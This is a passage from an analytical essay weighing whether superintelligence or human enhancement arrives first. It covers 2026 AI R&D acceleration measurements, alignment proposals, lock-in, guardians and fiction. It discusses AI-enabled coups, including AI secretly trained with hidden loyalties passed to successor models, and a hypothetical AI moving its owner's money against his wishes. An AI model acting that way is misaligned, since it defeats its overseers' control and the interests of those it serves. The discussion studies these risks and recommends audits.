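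Bostrom supports the claim that improvement gets easier with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He supposes that computers doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the research needed to sustain the doublings grew about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that improvement was getting harder. He finds the same pattern in medicine, where a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

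He has other reasons for doubt:

- If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and one-tenth can't, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster.
- Chips need energy, minerals and expensive factories, and their transistors are already close to the size of atoms.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and several other tasks. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

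Chalmers argued that small differences between designers produce large differences in what they design, since Turing invented the computer and an average person would not have. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas.

These are good objections to Bostrom's equation and to Chalmers's example. They are weaker against Davidson and Houlden, who agree that ideas get harder to find and build this into *r*. The disagreement is about whether ideas get harder faster than AI researchers multiply, and Moore's law is a poor example for a sceptic to use here. Transistor counts that double every two years double about 21 times in 43 years, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is only about four doublings. That makes *r* roughly 5, far above the level an explosion needs. This isn't evidence that *r* is 5 for AI,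 because chips differ from software and twice as many transistors don't do twice as much research. But it does show that progress can be very fast while research productivity falls, if effort grows quickly enough.

Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate is now the length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models can generally complete. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that by early 2025 this length was doubling about every seven months. Task length isn't the same as intelligence, but it is more relevant to automating research than a chess rating is.

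His point about bottlenecks holds up best. It suggests that any burst will end, perhaps well short of machines that surpass people as far as people surpass mice. But a burst that ended early could still bring superintelligence before enhanced people. Even if AI research sped up only tenfold, ten years of it would fit into one.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

Until 2026 nearly all of this was theory. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude was doing. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that no area had reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic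 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that using AI systems to judge AI's work, as the index does, is risky.

AI can do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below twofold, and it considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible.

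The best outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its results on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's wider range for the true speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. A burst of hiring or a large new dataset might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

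Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details would give "a roadmap for others to go faster". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position gains from appearing close to an intelligence explosion. But METR reached its own conclusions, and Anthropic's public report had given the lower figure.

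METR and Anthropic also disagreed about how close Anthropic was to its early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If a company needs several months and an outside review to tell whether it has crossed such a threshold, it could be well into an intelligence explosion before it knows.

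Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. If that were accurate, and all other work went at its old speed, an overall doubling of speed would mean that AI was helping with only a little over half of the work. People tend to overestimate such gains, and the reports concern a newer model than those used for most of the period METR measured, so this calculation is rough. It is consistent with Thorstad's point that the slowest steps set the pace. In June, Anthropic had already found that human review of code was slowing its work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR, however, saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

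OpenAI's figures are just as uneven. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. People still set the direction and did much of the hardest work.

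An intelligence explosion requires research to keep getting faster because the models it produces are better researchers. A speed-up that stayed at twofold would only cut twenty years of progress to ten. METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing, as it would at the start of a feedback loop, but one year is too short to tell a self-sustaining loop from a one-off gain that has yet to level off. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published at the end of November, says there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

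Some forecasters have moved much further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt was not a sceptic about AI, so his underestimate is a reason to take short estimates more seriously, though it doesn't establish the value of *r*.

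### How close people are to posthuman capacities

A treatment that restores lost speech or adds a few IQ points doesn't make anyone posthuman in Bostrom's sense. By that standard, every route to enhancement is still at an early stage.

Embryo selection is the only route to higher intelligence that parents can already buy. A company reads the DNA of several IVF embryos and adds up the small effects of many gene variants to give each embryo a score. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. In 2024, the Guardian reported that the American company Heliospect Genomics was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and claimed a gain of more than six points.

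Better scores would help, but the gain from a single round of selection is limited. Suppose that genes account for half of the variation in IQ and that a score captures all of it. Siblings' scores would then have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 12 points, and the best of a hundred would be about 19 points above it. Two average parents would have a child about as bright as some children already in every school.

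Going much further would take many edits to one embryo, or several rounds of selection with eggs and sperm grown in a laboratory. In September 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 eggs from human skin cells. About 9% developed for six days after fertilisation, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The researchers expected to need at least another ten years before they could try the method in patients.

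Gene editing is further along for single genes. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui altered one gene in embryos that became three children, the first two born in 2018. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editing drug that a team had designed in about six months for his particular mutation. The drug corrected only one error in his liver, while intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most of which scientists can't yet identify with confidence.

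Brain implants mostly restore abilities. By early 2026, Neuralink had put its device in about twenty people, who used it to control computers. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco decoded attempted speech from two women who could no longer talk clearly, at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Even a faster link between brain and computer wouldn't by itself make anyone think faster. The closest result to enhancement comes from a 2018 experiment by Hampson and colleagues on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, when a patient remembered something successfully, then stimulated it with similar patterns. Scores on memory tests rose by about a third. Nobody has shown that this would give a healthy person a better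 memory than the best human memories.

Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of what its neurons do, and a model that turns the two into a working copy. In 2024, the FlyWire project completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simple simulation based on the map could predict which neurons make a fly feed or groom itself. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about one five-hundredth of the whole, along with recordings from many of the same neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's.

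The cost of mapping neurons shows how far brain emulation has to go. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, puts it at about $16,500 a neuron for the first worm and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Doing it for a billion dollars would require a price of about a cent a neuron, almost 10,000 times lower. A map also leaves out a good deal that may matter, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with learning. Even a perfect emulation would start as an ordinary person and become posthuman when somebody ran her faster or improved her.

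Treatments for ageing have the longest record in animals. In 2009, researchers reported that rapamycin, started late in life, lengthened the lives of male mice by 9% and female mice by 14%. If it did as much for people, a woman who would have died at 80 would live to about 91. That would not make her close to posthuman, since the longest confirmed human life is 122 years. The evidence in people is much thinner. The PEARL trial, which reported in 2025, gave healthy older people low doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks and found no significant change in abdominal fat, its main measure, though some women gained muscle.

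A more ambitious approach, called partial reprogramming, switches on genes that make old cells behave more like young ones. In January 2026, American regulators allowed Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial, in people with damage to the optic nerve. If the treatment works, it will show that doctors can rejuvenate one tissue, which is a far smaller problem than keeping every organ young for 200 years.

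### Research and waiting

AI could shorten some of this work enormously and some of it hardly at all. Research consists of finding out what to do, and more or better thinking can speed it up. Waiting is time that has to pass however clever the researchers are, such as the years before a child grows up. If *R* is the years of research left, *W* the years of waiting and *s* the speed-up that AI gives to research, the total is:

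*R*/*s* + *W*

The years in the next table are made up to illustrate the difference, and are not forecasts.

| Route | Research | Waiting | No speed-up | Twofold | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced children | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 25 years | 21 years | 20 years |
| A treatment for ageing | 15 years | 10 years | 25 years | 17.5 years | 11.5 years | 10 years |
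| Brain emulation | 40 years | None | 40 years | 20 years | 4 years | 5 months |

Without AI, enhanced children grow up ten years before anyone runs an emulation. If AI makes research 1.5 times faster, the two arrive together, and if it makes research ten times faster, emulation comes 17 years before the children grow up. AI therefore gives the advantage to the route with the least waiting that research can't shorten, even if that route looks the most distant today. Emulation is also the route on which people are least sure that the resulting person would still be them.

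Emulation would involve some waiting, because building microscopes and data centres and scanning a whole brain take time. If ten of the forty years were spent waiting, a tenfold speed-up of the rest would bring the total down to 13 years instead of four. More machines could cut that further, but AI would need robots and factories to build them.

For the same reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects drug development to speed up less than fields that rely on reasoning or simulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, did in one year what would have taken about 80 years of experiments. But knowing a protein's shape doesn't show whether a drug that binds to it is safe to take for thirty years.

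Institutions cause some of the delays. A key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the companies had the results of their large trial, possibly because American rules require 15 days' public notice. Governments could shorten delays like that if they wanted to.

Money can shorten trials too. Suppose that a trial of an ageing drug needs 600 deaths before its result is reliable, and that 2% of the volunteers die each year. Enrolling 30,000 people instead of 3,000 would shorten the trial from about ten years to about one. But a drug that slows ageing might make little difference in its first year, and a larger trial won't make a side effect that takes eight years to develop appear any sooner. Good simulations might eventually replace some of this waiting, but researchers would first have to wait for results from real people to check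 the simulations against.

The wait may matter less than it seems for people hoping to live a very long time. A man of 60 only needs a treatment that keeps him alive until the next improvement, even if no one has proved that it will carry him to 150. He could have a posthuman capacity for health decades before he is old enough for anyone to confirm it. A child whose parents chose her genes, however, has to grow up before she can work on a hard problem, and no later treatment can speed that up.

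### Which order is more likely

Today's AI won't speed up biology tenfold. That would take something close to AI that can do most research without people. By then the same systems could also be working on their own successors, so research on human enhancement would speed up at about the time the intelligence explosion begins.

Suppose this happens in five years and the illustrative figures are otherwise right. Researchers would by then have done five years of the work at the old pace. If research then went ten times faster, emulation would arrive 3.5 years later, a treatment for ageing 11 years later and grown-up enhanced children 20.5 years later. If superintelligence took one year from the same starting point, it would come before all three, and emulation could come first only if its research went at least 35 times the old pace. If superintelligence took ten years, emulation would come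 first. Enhanced children would come before superintelligence only if superintelligence took more than 20.5 years.

Superintelligence would therefore come first in a fast takeoff under almost any assumptions about biology, while in a slow one either could come first. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI research also has a head start. AI was already speeding it up at Anthropic, and developers have strong commercial reasons to use their best systems for it first. METR found that Anthropic's staff were using models more capable than any the company had released. Drug designers elsewhere did not have access to those models.

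Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers which of AI's large effects might come first, and its candidates include faster medical research and brain emulation. In one scenario, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes fairly little until a breakthrough leads quickly to superintelligence, so institutions and human bodies are much as they are now when it arrives. In another, AI first speeds up the economy and every kind of research, though research still needs people, and the intelligence explosion comes later. Enhancement has a real chance of coming first only in a scenario like the second.

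Forethought finds the silent path less convincing than many people do. It argues that current systems are already close to being able to transform other fields, and that technology seldom advances in one large jump. Both are good reasons to expect AI to change medicine before superintelligence arrives. But changing medicine is much easier than producing posthumans. For example, researchers could find twice as many drugs each year without extending the longest human lives.

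Forethought also thinks people can influence the order by investing in some technologies and slowing others. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold can advance biology without being able to design their successors, so funders could support them while AI companies slowed work on general systems. If Thorstad is right and progress stalls at systems that are useful but not superhuman, AI would similarly advance biology before superintelligence arrived, without anyone planning it.

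Pausing the development of more advanced AI would help some routes to enhancement far more than others. A two-year pause would do little for reprogenetics, but if existing AI sped up biological research tenfold during it, scientists could do twenty years' worth of work on emulation or ageing.

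## Who would choose once an aligned superintelligence exists

If superintelligence comes before enhanced people, anyone who becomes posthuman will do so in a world that already contains far more intelligent minds. If developers solve alignment, so that these minds act as the people they affect would want, people would survive, and the means of enhancement might exist within a few years. But people might still not decide for themselves how far and how fast to change, because a superintelligence could act in their interests without leaving the choice to them.

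### Fast machines and slow people

An intelligence explosion that takes a year doesn't require anyone to change within that year. Machines could go from human level to superintelligence while a woman is 50, and she could then spend centuries enhancing herself. If she improved her memory and reasoning by 1% a year, she would need about 70 years to double them and about 460 to make them a hundred times better. She could get used to each step, and stop if she disliked the direction.

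She would need a treatment for ageing early on, or she would probably die before the first doubling. She would also need protection from faster neighbours, who could otherwise buy or take the land and energy she lived on. Writers who expect competition to replace people conclude that some authority, or guardian, has to restrain the competitors. The guardian could be a single superintelligence or a group of governments whose machines enforce an agreement, and it would have to keep its promises to her for hundreds of years.

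### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want and act on the answer. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", meaning what he would want if he knew the facts, is box B. On harder questions, the machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".

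Three quantities limit how far the machine should trust a prediction:

- Spread is how uncertain the prediction is.
- Muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict each other. Someone who would complain about getting a banana, and also about not getting one, is muddled.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now.

The machine would act where many people's predicted wishes agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky gives the example of people whose distant future selves will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can yet understand. This might justify stopping people from destroying the world's cheesecake, but not filling everyone's life with it.

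He guessed that people would want the machine to give civilisation "emergency first aid" rather than decide their futures for them. It might set a few background rules that worked like laws of nature and were simple enough for anyone to learn. He would repeal ageing, which is a background rule of the present world. As people grew wiser, their direct votes could replace the machine's predictions. His advice to humanity after a singularity was "Take it sloooow". He has since said that nobody could get such a machine right on the first try, so the proposal is most useful as an account of what success might look like.

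Predicting a person's choice, even very accurately, is different from letting them make it. If a superintelligence predicted correctly for 99% of people and acted without asking, it would give the wrong life to about 80 million of the eight billion now alive. Asking people first would catch many of those mistakes. It would also matter to some of those whose choices were predicted correctly, since they might want to decide for themselves even if they made the expected choice.

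### Keeping a share while deciding

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people could take their time deciding what they want without a single guardian choosing for them. It assumes that people with aligned AI can copy their rivals' strategies, which Carlsmith questions. If people and their AI systems started with 90% of the world's resources, they could expect to keep roughly 90% of the influence. While people deliberated, the AI systems would compete for them and collect "flexible influence", such as money and computing power, that people could use for whatever they later decided they wanted.

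Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory and AI, objected that people make mistakes, and an AI that respects their mistaken choices will lose to one that doesn't. Suppose a man insists on keeping his savings in his family's failing company. His share of the future shrinks if his AI obeys, but if it moves the money against his wishes, he keeps his share and loses some of his control.

Christiano answered that the AI should follow broader instructions, such as to make its owner money and keep him in control of it, and that it should serve what the owner would prefer on reflection. Another reader asked whether the owner would do this reflecting himself or the AI would predict the result, and pointed out that if the two disagreed, the owner as he was now would probably be unhappy. Christiano accepted that no particular process of reflection is certain to capture what someone really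 wants. A person's more reflective self might be selfish and opposed to his present values.

People's deliberations could also go wrong. Christiano worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. If everyone had AI systems that were better at persuasion than any human, views might spread because the most persuasive systems promoted them. People would still have their share of the world, but might use it for something they had been talked into.

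### A long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then work out what kind of future would be best, in a period he calls the long reflection. He guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on this before making major irreversible changes. He is cautiously optimistic about enhancing human abilities, and thinks keeping humanity as it is forever might waste most of its potential. The long reflection would therefore postpone the larger steps towards a posthuman future without ruling them out.

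Unless people could get treatment for ageing near the start of the reflection, everyone who agreed to it would die long before anybody reached a conclusion. A medicine that people could stop taking seems reversible enough for the rules to allow, although a world without deaths from old age would be a very large change.

Hanson has called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea". He objects that stopping everyone from making large changes for so long would require something like a strong world government. People with that much power might also find reasons to keep reflecting. But a long reflection could allow a lot of experimentation if it restricted only irreversible changes.

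MacAskill doubts that anyone could pick the right future in advance. In the 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, he argues that a civilisation could survive and be pleasant to live in, yet still miss most of its potential value because of a single moral mistake. For example, people in a rich and peaceful future might mistreat vast numbers of digital minds without realising that these minds could suffer. He has since used "viatopia" to mean a society on track for a very good future, whatever that future turns out to be. Such a society would keep many options open and share power widely enough for people to notice and correct mistakes.

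### How early decisions could become permanent

Lock-in is a state in which early decisions about values or power become very hard to reverse. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and run institutions that competently pursued them for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution, it could defend itself unless an outside civilisation was strong enough to stop it.

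Past regimes changed because rulers died, successors had other ideas, and soldiers sometimes joined a rebellion. An AI system needn't die or change its values, and it would not rebel if its makers had aligned it with the regime. Its makers could also preserve a whole mind that understood what they had meant, leaving later officials less freedom to reinterpret a written constitution.

Digital copying makes such long periods plausible. Suppose the values exist in nine copies, each with a 1% chance of being corrupted in any year. Once a year, the machines compare the copies and replace any that differ from the majority. The values are lost only if at least five copies are corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 80 million years, whereas a single copy would last about a century on average. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, so a computer virus that reached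 all nine copies could still destroy them together.

A regime that thought enhancement was wicked could keep it illegal for all that time, and one that thought everyone should be enhanced could enforce that view for just as long. But the technology that could preserve such a tyranny could also preserve a person's right to be left alone, and the woman who wants to change over several centuries needs that right to be permanent. If a new majority could cancel it every few years, she would be taking a great risk by changing slowly.

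In an essay from the same 2025 series, MacAskill points out that people who can live indefinitely and modify themselves could also lock in their own values. A zealot who was free to choose how he changed could make his faith unshakeable before anyone had a chance to argue with him, which would leave him no real prospect of choosing again.

### Decisions that can't wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that building an aligned superintelligence and asking it how to avoid lock-in won't work for every problem, because some decisions will come before the superintelligence does, and others will be harder to make well once it exists.

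Agreements to share power may be easier to reach before anyone knows who will control the first superintelligence. Suppose that three companies each have a one-in-three chance of controlling it. Each might prefer a guaranteed third of the benefits to a gamble on getting everything, since a third would give its owners most of what they wanted. Once one company has won, it has much less reason to agree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this initial uncertainty, which it calls a "veil of ignorance", among the reasons for acting early, along with the precedents that early decisions set and the time that some preparations take.

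MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed to illustrate how badly haste might affect decisions. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a very different and much riskier course.

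Governments could decide some questions about enhancement now that would be difficult to settle in a hurry, such as whether an upload is a legal person, whether anyone may own a copy of somebody else's mind, and whether parents may make irreversible changes to a child. These rules might be wrong, since nobody has experience with uploads. It would help if governments immediately protected people's right to refuse enhancement and set dates for reviewing most of the other rules.

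### Who controls access

An AI could serve one owner perfectly and be a disaster for everyone else. It would not be aligned in the sense used here, since most of the people it affected would want something different, but it might pass every test its owner cared about. Solving the technical part of alignment could make a takeover easier, because the owner could trust the system to carry it out.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. AI systems openly loyal to a head of state or company chief could replace officials who might have refused an illegal order. Somebody could also train a system to serve them secretly, and that system could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build. Or a group could gain a decisive advantage just by having better AI than everyone else. Anthropic already has a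 mild form of exclusive access through its unreleased models.

Control over enhancement would give such a group an unusually strong hold on everyone else. Suppose people stay young by taking a treatment every year, and a ruler owns the only factory. The ruler could slowly kill an opponent just by withholding the treatment. The ruler would have much less power if one dose lasted for life or if any hospital could make the treatment, so the form enhancement takes could matter as much as its price.

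A ruler might also refuse to let anyone else become more intelligent, since a population of geniuses would be harder to fool and might find a way to overthrow the ruler. Longer lives and better moods would be safer to grant, so people could be healthy, cheerful and grateful for centuries without getting the enhancements that would help them question the ruler's power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, setting rules that stop them from helping with coups, and giving several independent groups access to powerful AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly recommends spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries. But if hundreds of groups had superintelligence, one might use it to design a weapon or start expanding without limit. A handful of groups that could check one another would be safer on both counts,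 though they could also make a deal at everybody else's expense.

### When nothing people do matters

People could keep control of their own lives and still find that nothing useful depended on them. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky raises this worry about the Culture, the rich and peaceful civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where vastly superior machines are in charge. He objects that even if the machines are kind, people have become minor characters in their own history. He asks whether anyone who already had health, a long life and the prospect of further growth would want to create such machines right away.

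His alternative is a guardian that isn't a person. It would have no experiences or ambitions, and would be more like a law of nature than a superior. People could increase their own intelligence at whatever pace made for a good life, and decide much later whether to create greater minds. They wouldn't have to live among people who outclassed them in everything. But this arrangement wouldn't help a cancer researcher who wanted her work to save lives, because a machine with no experiences could cure cancer just as well.

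Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) goes further into the problem. If machines only took people's jobs, people could fill their time with exercise, study and raising children. With advanced enough technology, those activities would lose much of their practical point as well. A drug could keep someone fit, an implant could teach her Portuguese, and a robot might comfort her son more patiently than she could after a bad night. Bostrom offers several replies:

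- Life could be enormously enjoyable.
- People could have experiences worth having for their own sake, such as understanding a deep truth or seeing something beautiful.
- They could do things for the sake of doing them.
- They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball with a club instead of carrying it to the hole.
- They would still have ties to other people and to traditions, which can give them things that only they can do.

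The last reply is the strongest against the charge of redundancy. Some real purposes depend on a particular person, and machine intelligence can't make them pointless. A woman may want her own father at her wedding, and a wittier guest can't take his place. Someone who promises to look after a grave is also promising to do it personally.

Artificial purposes are less satisfying for people who want to discover something. A guardian could leave part of mathematics unexplored so that people had theorems to prove. But a mathematician who knew the guardian could finish the work in a second might feel she was solving a puzzle rather than discovering something. Bostrom assumes that people in a solved world could reshape their own minds, so she could have that feeling removed. But he recognises that a life can be boring even if the person living it never feels bored.

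More intelligence wouldn't make people useful again either. If a guardian were a million times more capable than a woman today, and she made herself a thousand times more capable, the guardian would still be a thousand times more capable than her. She might have excellent reasons to upgrade, such as understanding physics or making better jokes with her friends, but she would be disappointed if she did it to be needed.

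A guardian superintelligence could do any job for people without defeating its purpose, except deciding what to want. It could tell a town how to build a bridge, and even predict how the town would vote, but the townspeople would be choosing only if their vote could change the result.

### What a guardian could impose

A guardian that protected slow people would need to be able to find and stop any machine that was preparing to take over, even a hidden one. The same abilities would let it find and stop a woman who was about to upgrade, or keep her from climbing mountains because she might fall. People would have to rely on its goals, and on whatever limits they had managed to place on it, to keep it from using its power this way.

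A superintelligence that can forbid things but never command them could still decide how people live. If ten ways of life are possible and it forbids nine, it has chosen the tenth. Yudkowsky would make it easier for the machine to prevent things than to bring them about, which would work as intended only if it seldom prevented anything. He also wanted the machine to keep its reasoning to itself, because people who could ask it for answers might stop thinking for themselves. But if it won't explain why it has forbidden something, people will struggle to tell whether it is protecting them or interfering.

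Yudkowsky acknowledged the risk of coercion. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He also mentioned that everyone might be "uploaded whether they like it or not", as an example of what might horrify people today about the future. A reader who found this disturbing asked why the design couldn't guarantee individual rights. Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that writing them in would amount to taking over the world. He expected the system that people eventually chose to include a bill of rights, but he wouldn't put one in himself.

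His main argument for starting with collective decisions is that people could later switch to individual ones, but not the reverse. An individual system would permanently fix the programmers' rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. In his example, a machine that acted only on a six-month-old's own wishes might turn her into something very strange, because nothing in her present mind specifies that she should grow up to be human.

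That is a good reason not to run everything on individual wishes, but the same reasoning supports protecting at least one individual right from the start. An adult who refuses to be uploaded can change her mind later, but she can't undo an upload that destroyed her brain. A rule against changing competent adults without their consent therefore keeps more options open than it closes. It might need exceptions, such as for someone too ill to answer.

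As a final safeguard, Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome before the machine starts and can only approve or reject it. The job would be impossible, since a good future may look as strange to us as modern life would to someone from 1800. The safeguard would also end once the machine was running.

A permanent off switch would last longer, but it would let whoever controlled it end the guardian's protection. Suppose that any one of 100 governments could switch the guardian off, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The guardian would last about ten years on average, which is too short for someone who plans to take centuries. If 51 governments had to agree, it would probably last much longer, but 50 governments that believed it had become a tyrant could not switch it off.

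### Someone who wants to change tonight

Suppose Ana, who is 45 and healthy, asks for an upgrade that would make her memory and reasoning a thousand times better by morning. Nobody can reverse it, because her old brain couldn't hold the new mind. She understands the risks and nobody is pressuring her, but her husband and daughter beg her not to do it. None of the proposals was written for this case, so the answers in the table are inferences from their general principles.

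| Who or what decides | What Ana could probably do tonight | What might stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | Upgrade if the background rules allow it | A prediction that she would regret it, or a rule that people must grow gradually |
| Christiano's aligned assistants | Upgrade at her own expense | Her own AI's judgement of what she would want on reflection |
| Ord's long reflection | Make smaller changes that she could reverse | A delay on major irreversible changes, if it covers individuals |
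| MacAskill's viatopia | Upgrade if it gives her no power over others | A rule against fixing her values permanently |
| Pure individual choice | Upgrade | Nothing |
| A small ruling group | Whatever the group allows | Fear that she might become a rival |

Predicting whether Ana would regret an upgrade is harder than it looks. She might be delighted afterwards, but an upgrade could delight anyone, including people it had ruined. The guardian would also have to ask whether the present Ana would recognise what the later Ana was pleased about. If the new mind thought her marriage had been trivial, its approval would be poor evidence that the upgrade had been good for her.

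Ana would lose little if the guardian made her wait ten years. With medicine that gave her a life expectancy of 1,400 years, she would have less than a 1% chance of dying during the delay. She could try smaller enhancements, talk to people who had taken larger ones, and see whether she still wanted the same thing at 55. The guardian could also save a scan of her brain before the upgrade, but waking the scan might not bring Ana back, and the upgraded woman would still exist.

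The delay would still be an imposition, and Ana could reasonably say that a guardian that made her wait ten years for her own good might later make her wait a hundred. A fixed limit would help, as would a rule against extending it after she applied. The guardian would have a stronger reason to restrict her if the upgrade let her threaten other people, but it could limit what she could own or build and leave her mind alone.

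The case changes if she is dying. If she has heart disease, the guardian can repair her heart tonight and leave the question of her mind until later. But if a disease is destroying her brain and only an upload can save her, she will die under a rule that makes everybody wait ten years.

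## How fiction has answered the question

Novelists have been imagining posthuman futures since before Good described an intelligence explosion. Unlike philosophers and forecasters, they need characters that readers can follow, and a mind far beyond any human one may be impossible to follow.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, were perhaps the first people to run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place unknowable, godlike civilisations millions of years away. Now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable quite soon, and even a story about people settling the planets would be set in a future they couldn't foresee.

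Vinge had met the problem much earlier. In his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), scientists link a chimpanzee's brain to a computer and make it as clever as a person. Vinge wanted to write a sequel in which a human gets the same treatment. John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Analog*, told him he couldn't write that story and neither could anyone else. In a later summary that Centauri Dreams quotes, Vinge wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". In an essay on the singularity in science fiction, Broderick (2012) compares the minds beyond it to the angels in Rilke's poems, whose embrace would kill a person.

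Writers have found several ways round the wall, and the way they choose largely settles what happens to people in the story.

### The people left behind

The simplest solution is to write about characters who don't change. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens called the Overlords arrive, end war and poverty, and govern Earth kindly for generations. Then young children all over the world develop psychic powers. They merge into a single mind and leave to join a vast disembodied intelligence, which the Overlords serve but can never join.

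In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, humanity gets a posthuman future, but no adult has any part in it. Nobody asks the parents, and the children are too young to understand what they are becoming. No more children are born, and one community of bereaved parents blows up its own island. The last man alive watches as the children dissolve the Earth. Clarke wrote in a note at the front that the opinions in the book were not his, which is a good reason not to read it as his forecast.

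Chiang (2000) imagines a much quieter outcome in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a very short story in the form of a journal editorial. Enhanced people, or "metahumans", have taken over science. They share their findings from mind to mind by digital neural transfer, so human journals can print only second-hand accounts translated into human language. Nobody has sent the journal any original research for 25 years. The remaining human scientists try to interpret metahuman papers and devices.

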